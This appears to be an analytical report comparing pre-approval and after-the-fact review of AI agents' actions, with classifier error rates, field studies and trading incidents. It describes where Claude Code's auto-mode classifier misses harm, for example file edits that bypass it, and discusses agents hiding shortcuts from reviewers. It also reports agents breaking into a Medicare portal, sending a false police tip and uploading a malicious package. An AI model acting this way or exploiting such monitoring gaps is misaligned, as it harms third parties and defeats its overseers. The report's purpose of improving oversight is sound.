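Some AI agents have permission rules that work like word lists. In Claude Code, for example, users can write rules that allow or block any command, file or web address matching a pattern. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) found that these patterns could enforce at most about 17% of the security instructions that users write for the agent in plain language. No pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", for instance, because the patterns don't inspect what a file contains.

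Auto mode's classifier instead judges what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. By default it has more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or sending information outside the organisation, and a short list of exceptions. An organisation can edit these rules and tell the classifier which systems to trust. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent decided itself as unauthorised unless the user has approved it. A request to "clean up my branches" would therefore not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

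The classifier checks each action in up to two stages. In the first, a model instructed to block if in doubt gives a quick yes or no. Most actions pass. If an action doesn't pass, the model processes the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and decides whether to block the action.

Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the classifier because the agent might talk the classifier into approving something, and a malicious web page might mislead both. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at spotting overeager actions. Removing the user's messages reduced misses but made the classifier block things the user had plainly asked for.

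The online shop's agent tried to refund $800 for an $80 kettle. A rule that flags refunds above $500 would have caught the error, but it would also flag every legitimate refund above that amount. A classifier that checks the conversation could have detected the mismatch if the customer had mentioned the price. If the agent had instead looked up the price in the shop's database, a classifier that can't see tool results would have had nothing to compare with the $800.

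### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic measured the classifier in March 2026, when it ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, of 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

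The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but also let through about one in nine of the real overeager actions that the first stage had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, the user might have approved a similar action earlier or made a request too vague to cover what the agent did.

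The 17% figure represents about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The test therefore excluded harmful actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for the classifier to detect.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to test the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work that a command could destroy. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks while making the changes, but Apollo had held others back. Among the held-back attacks, the classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.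 If its miss rate on these attacks was 12% at first, it would now be about 8%, so most of the improvement appears to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

Another test provides less evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode's protections. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with instructions hidden in material they read, and none succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. With the protections off, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded.

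Independent researchers found many more misses in harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target or the acceptable risk vague. In this April 2026 test, auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions, partly because the classifier does not check file edits inside the user's project. These edits made up 37% of all the actions that changed something, and an agent can sometimes use one to do what the classifier would have blocked as a command. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

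Ji and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests that would be hard to judge. The classifier had also missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of human testers. A company can't assume that any of these figures applies to its own agents, whose work may be nothing like the tests.

Checking the context doesn't catch everything either, because the same command can have different effects in different places. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command does hidden damage, and paired each with a task in which the same command does no damage. With no approval system, 72% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 63% under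 auto mode using an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's.

Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then shows a model what changed. Caper cut the harm to 8% and blocked only 1% of the safe twins. When the same model judged commands without seeing their effects, it blocked 62% of the twins. A company could use this method for commands that change files, but it can't test a payment or an email to a customer this way, because those take effect in someone else's system.

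### Nine harmful actions among 1,009 flags

Suppose the company with 100,000 actions a day installs a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The filter flags nine of the ten harmful actions and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of the flagged actions are harmful.

The ten reviewers can read all 1,009 flags in about a third of their day. If they recognise every harmful action, they find nine a day, compared with 0.3 from a random 3% sample. But they read about 112 flags for each harmful action, and a reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 99% of the time. If they recognise only 60% of the harmful actions, they find between five and six a day.

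When harm is this rare, the false positive rate determines nearly all of the workload. The table keeps recall at 90%.

| False positive rate | Actions flagged per day | Share of flags that are harmful | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,009 | 0.2% | 17 |
| 1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 4 |
| 0.4% | 409 | 2.2% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 109 | 8.3% | 1 |

For half the flagged actions to be harmful, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless actions. A company under pressure to shorten the queue may choose the same remedy as Raymond James and not notice that its filter now misses more harmful actions.

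A blocking classifier avoids some of this work because nobody has to read each flag. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm may lead only to a retry. The company would need to check that the classifier is on, though, because agents built with Anthropic's development kit still start in manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

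### The elusion rate

The filter leaves 98,991 actions unflagged, one of which is harmful. The elusion rate, the share of unflagged actions that are harmful, is therefore about 0.001%. The company has to estimate this rate by reading a random sample of the unflagged actions.

After reviewing the flagged actions, the reviewers have time to read 1,991 more a day, about 2% of the unflagged ones. By the rule of three, they need to read about 297,000 unflagged actions (3 × 98,991) to have a 95% chance of finding one missed case. That takes about 149 days, during which about 149 harmful actions go through unflagged.

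Until the company finds a harmful action in the sample, it can only set an upper limit on how many the filter misses. The next table shows what the company could conclude, with 95% confidence, if the sample contained no harmful actions and the filter kept catching nine a day.

| Days of sampling with no harmful action found | Most the filter could be missing per day | Lowest recall consistent with this |
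|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 6% |
| 7 | 21 | 30% |
| 30 | 5 | 64% |
| 149 | 1 | 90% |

After a clean first day, the filter's recall could be 90% or 6%. The company can't judge the filter by a low elusion rate alone either. Only ten of the 100,000 actions are harmful, so the elusion rate would be just 0.01% even if the filter flagged nothing. The rate becomes informative when the company converts it into a number of missed actions and compares that with the number caught.

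The company could find missed actions faster by looking where they are likely, as Blair and Maron did. Suppose each day's missed action is among the 4,000 or so payments, deletions and changes to live systems. If the reviewers read 1,500 of those that the filter did not flag, they have at least a 37% chance of finding it that day and a 95% chance of finding one within a week. That leaves 491 reviews a day for everything else, so if the missed actions are routine emails instead, it would take more than a year and a half to have a 95% chance of finding one.

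## What happened where organisations switched between checking before and checking after?

People who expect a check may behave better before anyone checks them, and people who have to wait for approval may work more slowly or at greater cost. The error rates of reviewers and filters don't measure these effects, but field studies of road building, government purchasing, health payments and software have measured some of them. Few of these studies directly compare checking before with checking after, and most change one of the two while leaving the rest of the system alone.

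### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants, typically of about $8,800. Each village's project normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. After the villages had won their grants but before they started building, Olken's team told 283 of them that the agency would certainly audit their project. The auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting.

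Once the roads were finished, engineers working for Olken dug ten holes in each one to measure the sand, rock and gravel. The team also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. It compared its estimate of each road's cost with what the village said it had spent, and counted the difference as missing. Some material is lost even in honest construction, so the team built four short test roads to find out how much.

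| Share of reported spending that was missing | Usual 4% chance of an audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Road and smaller works, such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% |

Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, or roughly 30% of the missing money, though the estimate is not very precise. When Olken compared villages only within the groups used for the random assignment, the estimated reduction for the road alone fell to 4.8 points, and a reduction of that size could be due to chance.

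The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, rather than anything the auditors did. They visited one village in each subdistrict during construction and the others only after the engineers had taken their measurements, and the reduction did not differ significantly between the two groups. Recall therefore measures only part of an audit's value, because it leaves out the thefts that the threat of an audit prevented.

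Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money still went missing, partly because auditors rarely found proof of theft. They reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most of these were procedural. Half the villages had not kept their daily expenditure ledger properly, and 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. A missing receipt for cement is suspicious but doesn't prove that anyone stole the cement. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so they may have had more to fear from voters. Where the village head was up for re-election within two years, Olken estimates that an audit cut missing spending to about 6%.

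The auditors inspected the accounts and the construction site, but not the list of who got jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. About 30% of households surveyed had someone in paid work on the road. Officials may have replaced theft with favours, or they may have hired people they trusted to do the job well. Olken finds some evidence for favours but does not consider it conclusive. A firm that reviews only email could face a similar problem if its brokers start making promises by telephone instead.

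The road programme also had an approval step. It paid each grant in three instalments, and a village received the second and third only after an open meeting accepted an account of the spending so far. In some villages Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to these meetings, which raised attendance by about 40%. In others it added anonymous comment forms. Missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could again be due to chance.

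The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but did not reduce missing materials, which accounted for much more of the money. Olken suggests that workers had a personal interest in wages they were owed, while the whole village would have shared the benefit of tracing missing gravel. The experiment varied attendance but did not remove the meetings, so it can't show how much difference the approval step itself made. It does suggest that adding reviewers achieves little if they have no particular reason to look closely.

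### When a small chance of detection is enough

A simple condition describes when the threat of punishment should deter someone:

chance of detection × penalty > gain.

Here, a theft counts as detected only if it is punished, and the penalty includes any money the person must give back. Suppose a village official could steal $500. If the chance of punishment is 4%, the penalty must hurt the official more than losing $12,500 would to deter the theft. If punishment is certain, any penalty above $500 is enough. But if only one audit in five produces evidence that leads to punishment, the penalty must exceed $62,500 when the chance of an audit is 4%, and $2,500 when an audit is certain.

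The condition explains how a small sample can restrain staff even though it misses most of what they do. Suppose a broker earns $300 in commission from a false promise, and the firm's sample has a 3% chance of catching it. A penalty above $10,000 should deter the broker, and losing a career in the industry would cost far more.

People don't decide only by this calculation. In the Indonesian villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, about 72% of reported spending went into the roads, even though prosecutions were rare. The condition also doesn't apply to honest mistakes, such as those principals make while still learning FINRA's standards.

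### Fewer approvals for purchasing officers in Punjab

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), the economists Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat tested the effect of loosening advance checks. They worked with about 600 officials in Punjab, Pakistan, who buy everyday supplies for government offices. A separate accounting office checks the paperwork for each purchase before releasing payment. The experiment gave some officials more cash to spend without this check and limited the documents the accounting office could demand from them.

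These officials paid 9% less for goods of the same quality. The saving was larger where the accounting office tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. A supplier that expects to wait months for payment has a reason to charge more, so slow approval can cost more than the overcharging it prevents. The researchers also offered some officials bonuses for good purchasing, which worked mainly where the accounting office did not cause delays.

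VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, concludes that checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places. It recommends giving officials more freedom and rigorously auditing their purchases afterwards. The experiment supports the added freedom better than the audits, because it did not vary the amount of later auditing. Olken's results support the audits, but they come from another country and a different kind of spending.

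Everyday supplies suit review after the fact because an auditor can compare the price of a box of paper with what other offices paid. The same would be true of many refunds by the online shop's agent. An auditor would find it much harder to judge later whether a one-off database change had been worth its risk.

### Medicare's ambulance rides

Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people, switched from checking afterwards to checking in advance for some ambulance rides. It pays most claims first and tries to recover improper payments later, which is difficult if the company it paid has closed. In December 2014 it began asking ambulance companies in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina to seek approval for repeated, scheduled non-emergency rides, such as trips to dialysis. It later extended the programme nationwide.

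Mathematica, the research firm that evaluated the programme for Medicare, found that use of and spending on these rides fell sharply, with little sign of harm to patients' health overall. Some refused rides may still have been necessary, since an average can hide a patient who missed treatment. The rides were also unusually easy to approve in advance. Companies knew the schedule, and one approval could cover a series of trips, so most patients did not have to wait for a decision before each journey.

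In January 2026 Medicare began WISeR, a trial in six states that extends prior approval to some treatments Medicare considers prone to waste or misuse. Private companies review the requests using AI, and Medicare pays them a share of the spending they avert. This gives them a financial reason to refuse too much, so the savings alone can't show whether the trial is working. A company that rewarded its reviewers for each agent action they blocked would create the same incentive.

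### Apache's switch to commit-then-review

Open-source software projects have used both methods to check changes to their code, called patches. Under review-then-commit, other programmers must review a patch before it enters the project's shared code. Under commit-then-review, a trusted developer adds the patch first and others review it afterwards.

The Apache web server project adopted commit-then-review in 1998. According to *Commit-then-Review 1998*, a slide about the change, the main developers' time had become fragmented, and reviews did not coincide with the times people were working. After the change, developers committed changes before review when they expected the others to agree, and reviewers worked from the log.

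*Open source software peer review practices* (Rigby, German and Storey, 2008) studied how Apache used the two methods. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to five more large projects. The table gives the range of the projects' medians.

| | Review-then-commit | Commit-then-review |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first response | 2.3 to 6.5 hours | 1.9 to 4.0 hours |
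| Time to the end of the discussion | 23 to 46 hours | 5.6 to 19.4 hours |
| Author's time with the project | 275 to 564 days | 558 to 1,269 days |
| Issues raised per review | 1 to 2 | 1 |

At Apache, discussions were 37% shorter when code was committed before review, after adjustment for the size of the change, the experience of the people involved and the number of reviewers. But projects allowed only trusted developers to commit first, and these developers had more experience, as the table shows. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a project gave newcomers the same freedom.

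The figures for issues count only changes that drew a reply. At Apache, 74% of patches sent for prior review received one, compared with 8% of changes already committed. Reviewers in these projects comment only when they have something to add, so Rigby and colleagues treat a reply to a committed change as a sign of a possible problem. They can't tell how many of the other 92% anyone read.

One Apache developer feared that the practice would turn into "commit-then-whatever". Months with more commits also had more reviews, with a correlation of 0.80, which is some reassurance. But a few people did much of the reviewing. Apache's most active reviewers took part in 72% of its reviews of committed changes.

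A change that nobody reviews stays out of the code if review must come before the commit, but stays in under commit-then-review. About two thirds of the patches sent to FreeBSD, an operating system project, received no response. A patch that nobody has committed can't cause a fault, although its author may have wasted the work.

Apache had two protections against this. Any core developer could veto a change and have it removed, and reviewers usually responded within hours. Across the projects, only 2% to 3% of the issues with committed changes were found more than a week later, though this figure excludes faults that no reviewer noticed.

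Other research looks at who gives the approval. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, reports surveys from DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes more slowly, and their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. The surveys can't establish the cause, since an organisation with fragile systems may be more likely to set up an approval board, but they don't support the idea that a more distant approver makes changes safer. *Accelerate* recommends review by colleagues, who are more likely to understand the code.

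### A company that doubled its output

AI has made it harder for reviewers to keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that has been added to the shared version.

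The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, AI tools wrote about 90% of them. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
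| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but they also left far more unreviewed. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, there were 3,100 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 110 to about 990. Much of the added human review was approval without comment. The median reviewer gave roughly twice as many of these approvals, but still commented on about three pull requests a month.

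The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. The number of reversals per developer rose, but more slowly than the number of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. Their measures do not capture outages, hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain.

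Reversals are hard to interpret when human review is falling, because a company that reads less of its code might notice and reverse fewer faults even if just as many exist. The data also come from a single company with generous AI budgets, where developers chose when to start using the tools.

The company mostly changed who checked the code. The automated reviews largely took place before the merge, as the human ones had, so the results don't show what would happen if agents merged first and people reviewed a sample later. They show that human review can decline without anyone formally abandoning it. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, even though they needed no more rounds of revision.

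*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a broader study, found a less uniform decline across 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The share of non-AI pull requests with a human review stayed at about 80%, and the share for AI-written ones was typically about eight points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among a group the study calls fleet operators, the share with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. An organisation that tracks only its average review rate could miss such a decline among the people whose agents produce the most code.

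### AI agents pay no fines

In Indonesia, missing spending fell because officials expected an audit. An AI agent has no savings, career or licence to lose if a reviewer finds that it did something harmful. The finding changes the agent's later behaviour only if someone retrains the model, changes its instructions or withdraws a permission. A company that audits its agents but does nothing with the results has little reason to expect a similar improvement.

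In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), prompts that appealed to incentives had no detectable effect on how often agents succeeded, across 240 runs with two AI models and 60 tasks. A policy that changed the resources available to the agent raised its success rate on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Extra resources make an agent more capable, so deterrence doesn't explain this gain. Su measured task completion rather than rule-breaking, and the experiment can't rule out that a warning about audits would affect some models.

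Su argues that an incentive can change an agent's behaviour only by changing what the agent can do, receives or believes. Promising a bonus in a prompt changes only what the agent believes, and may not even change that. Limiting the size of refunds changes what the agent can do, so it works even if penalties have no effect.

Su also derives a limit on gaming, meaning the share of an agent's claimed successes that are false. If independent checks detect a false claim with probabilities *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the share can't exceed

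(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × ...

With two checks that detect 60% and 50% of false claims, the limit is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. The proof assumes that the penalty for a detected false claim is at least as large as the gain, which is much the same as the deterrence condition. If penalties don't affect the agent, the two checks still detect 80% of its false claims, but they give it no reason to make fewer.

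In Su's computer simulation, a full system of rewards, checks and permissions cut gaming from 33.3% to 11.5%. The simulated agents responded to incentives because Su designed them to, so the result shows how such a system could work but not how real agents would behave.

The same logic gives a reason to make audits unpredictable. If a company always checks every fifth task, an agent that can recognise the pattern could report honestly on that task and falsely on the other four without being caught. If the company instead picks one task in five at random, every false report has a 20% chance of being checked. Su's proposed system includes an audit scheduler, but the runs with real models compared prompts and resources, not audit schedules. The argument also applies only if the audit results change something about the agent.

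Training can provide that response. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a forbidden shortcut gains one point and reviewers check 10% of attempts, the penalty for a detected shortcut has to exceed ten points for the shortcut to lower the model's average score. Even then, the model may learn to hide the shortcut, which also avoids the penalty. Most companies that use agents don't train the models themselves, so they have to rely on instructions and permissions.

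Correcting a fault in every agent can be more effective than disciplining one employee. If an online shop finds that an agent refunded $800 for an $80 kettle, it can stop all its agents from refunding more than the customer paid. Suppose the fault would otherwise have occurred 1,000 times. If reviewing a 3% sample finds it after about 33 occurrences, the new limit prevents the remaining 967 or so. But the sample will probably miss a harmful action that happens only once, and a small chance of being caught does not discourage an agent as it might a human broker.

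Deterrence can still work on the people who set up the agents. An employee tempted to switch off a safeguard to save time can lose their job for it, so the company may gain more from telling staff that it audits their settings than from telling agents that it audits their actions.

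## When does review after the fact come too late?

Later review reduces harm only if someone can still undo part of it when the reviewer finds it, which depends on the kind of harm and how far it has spread by then. If the online shop's reviewer finds the $800 refund the next morning, the shop can still ask the customer for the difference. But if the agent had emailed the shop's customer list to a stranger, a reviewer who found the email just as quickly couldn't get the list back.

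### A rule for choosing

A company can compare the two methods by how much harm each fails to prevent. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *H* the harm it does, in dollars. With no review, the average loss per action is *p* × *H*.

Pre-approval stops a harmful action with probability *q*, which reduces the average loss to pH(1 − q). Later review finds a harmful action in time with probability *s*, and the company then recovers a share *r* of the harm, which leaves pH(1 − sr). The difference between the two losses is pH(q − sr), so pre-approval is worth choosing over later review if

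extra cost of pre-approval per action < pH(q − sr).

The extra cost includes reviewers' time, the delay, and the harmless actions that reviewers wrongly refuse.

Suppose reviewers stop 14% of harmful actions in advance, as Anthropic's testers did, so q is 0.14. Suppose also that later review finds 60% of harmful actions in time and the company recovers half of the harm from those, so sr is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. Later review then prevents or repairs more than twice as much harm as pre-approval, so it is the better choice even if pre-approval is free.

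Now suppose the harm is permanent, so r is 0. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and does $10,000 of damage, pH is $1, and pre-approval is worth up to 14 cents an action. That would pay for about 17 seconds of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour.

The table keeps pH at $1 and s at 60%, and shows the most that pre-approval would be worth per action. The last column uses the rate at which Claude Code's blocking classifier stopped the testers' dangerous commands.

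| Share of harm recoverable | Pre-approval stops 14% | Stops 60% | Stops 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 cents | 60 cents | 89 cents |
| 25% | Nothing | 45 cents | 74 cents |
| 50% | Nothing | 30 cents | 59 cents |
| 90% | Nothing | 6 cents | 35 cents |

At the same wage, a reviewer who examines 300 actions in an eight-hour day costs about 80 cents an action. Having people approve all 100,000 of the company's daily actions would therefore cost more than it saved, even if every harm were permanent and reviewers stopped 60% of them. Approval can save more than it costs for the 4,000 high-risk actions. Six of these are harmful, so p is 0.15%. If each harmful action does $10,000 of permanent damage, reviewers who stop only 14% of them still prevent an average of $2.10 in damage per action reviewed, compared with the 80 cents each review costs.

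An s of 60% favors later review, because with the company's 3% sample, s is at most 3% for a harmful action that happens once. The rule doesn't count the repeats that reviewers can prevent by finding one harmful action. It also uses averages, so a company that one deletion could bankrupt should spend more on prevention than the rule implies.

A company can also add pre-approval to later review. If the two methods miss harmful actions independently, adding pre-approval saves pHq(1 − sr) per action, which is never negative. In the first case, where pH is $1, it saves just under 10 cents per action.

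Delay matters because r usually falls with time. Suppose the company could recover 90% of a harm immediately, and that share halves every day. If q is 14% and s is 60%, later review does better only while r is above q/s, or about 23%. In this example, r falls below that level after just under two days.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In stock markets, a review may have to happen within seconds to be useful. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010 for brokers with direct access to the markets. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the rule requires controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits for a customer or the whole firm. Brokers also need controls against orders of the wrong price or size, judged individually or over a short period, and against apparent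 duplicates. A broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

On August 1, 2012, software at Knight Capital, a large US broker, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight had installed new order-routing code in stages over the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When orders for a new trading programme arrived on August 1, they activated the old code, which kept sending orders after it had filled the original ones.

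Knight's staff had chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, the firm's systems sent employees 97 automated emails that named the error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw huge positions building up on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't show the limits, fell behind when volume was high, and couldn't be used to stop new orders.

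The account where the positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to any automatic control. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic limit could have taken effect then, whereas the staff were still looking for the cause many minutes later.

In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's technical staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because orders then activated the old program on those servers too. The SEC faulted Knight for giving the staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

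### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares and entered an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader had typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The trader then checked the size of the order, but a data feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the order's value appeared as −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale.

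Citigroup's order-entry system had hard blocks, which traders could not override, and soft blocks, which they could override after seeing a warning. The order triggered 711 warnings in one pop-up window, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks, 65 of them were hard blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling through the list. A final confirmation box showed the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

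| Stage on May 2, 2022 | Value |
|---|---|
| Order the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading system | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks removed $248 billion, but they applied to each stock separately, and one of them stopped any order above $2 billion. The mistaken basket contained 349 stocks, with an average order of about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders passed. Citigroup's New York desk also had a hard limit of $4 billion on the total value of a basket. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have stopped the whole order, even though it was 69 times the value of the intended sale.

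The trading system was set to spread the sale over the day, and it suspended orders worth $163 billion as prices and order volumes moved. As a result, less than 1% of the $189 billion had sold when the trader cancelled the rest about 14 minutes later. Citigroup lost $48 million. One of the suspension controls would have stopped more, but staff had loosened its threshold from a 5% price move to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

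Human monitoring did little. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and its replacements did not escalate 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the PRA, and that team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million.

### Months to discover an agent's action

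AI developers have recently taken months to discover some of their own agents' harmful actions. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

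In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
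| Agent acts | June 19 | July 18 |
| Developer finds it | By August 12 | September 28 |
| Developer tells the agency | September 10 | October 7 |
| Days from action to notice | 83 | 81 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date Anthropic found the tip, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date Anthropic told the police.

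Faster review would not have removed all of the Medicare delay. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective search of billions of evaluation and training runs, then took about four more weeks to report it. It sent the report to an address for public tips, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15, so anyone else who found it could have used it for at least 88 days. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, nevertheless said the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

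The false tip did little harm because it went to spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. If a detective had followed it up, the 81-day delay would have been far too long. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A hard block on form submissions would have prevented the tip even if the model misunderstood its instructions.

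Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the tip and several similar cases as minimal. The company switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

A log is also of little use until someone searches the right part of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident in January 2026 in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. The company did not identify it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had not included the relevant ones. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further incidents of similar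 or worse severity.

Some harms spread too quickly for even a daily review to stop them. In another incident, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Android Authority reports that the package was online for about an hour, but 15 systems downloaded and ran it, and it exposed a security company's credentials. A reviewer who read the log the next morning could have warned the owners of those systems but could not have prevented the downloads.

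### Holds, staged releases and caps

A company can gain time for review without approving every action by placing a hold on actions, so that each one waits for a fixed period and then goes ahead unless someone objects. If the shop holds large refunds for four hours, a reviewer who finds the $800 error in that time can cancel the payment before any money is lost.

Suppose reviewers would eventually find 60% of harmful actions, but only half of those during the hold. Then s is 0.3 and r is 1, so the hold prevents 30% of the harm, compared with 14% for the weakest pre-approval in the table above. But if an agent requests a refund at midnight, a four-hour hold would end before the reviewers start work at nine, so the shop would need a longer hold overnight.

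*CoAgent* (2026) uses holds to coordinate agents that work on the same systems. Most actions run immediately because the software can reverse them if they conflict. It can't reverse external emails or payments, so it refuses those calls until the agents ahead in the order have finished, then notifies the waiting agent that it can proceed.

A staged release limits how many agents a new fault can affect. Suppose an update makes 1% of actions harmful, which would mean 1,000 harmful actions a day if all the company's agents had it. If the company first gives the update only to agents that do 5% of the work, they take 50 harmful actions a day. One reviewer who reads 300 of those agents' actions on the first day has a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action. Knight's staged installation did not protect it in this way, because the new trading programme that exposed the fault started only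 after installation was over.

A cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the fault. Barring refunds above the purchase price would have blocked the $800 payment, but it would not stop an agent from paying 1,000 undeserved refunds of $80 each. The shop therefore also needs a limit on the total. If it stops refunds at $4,000 an hour, it loses at most $4,000 in the first hour instead of $80,000. The limit will also block some legitimate refunds on a busy day, and someone has to decide whether to raise it.

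Caps make later review more attractive by reducing H. If a harmful refund can cost the shop at most $80, and one refund in 10,000 is harmful, pre-approval that stops 14% of harmful refunds is worth about a tenth of a cent per refund checked.

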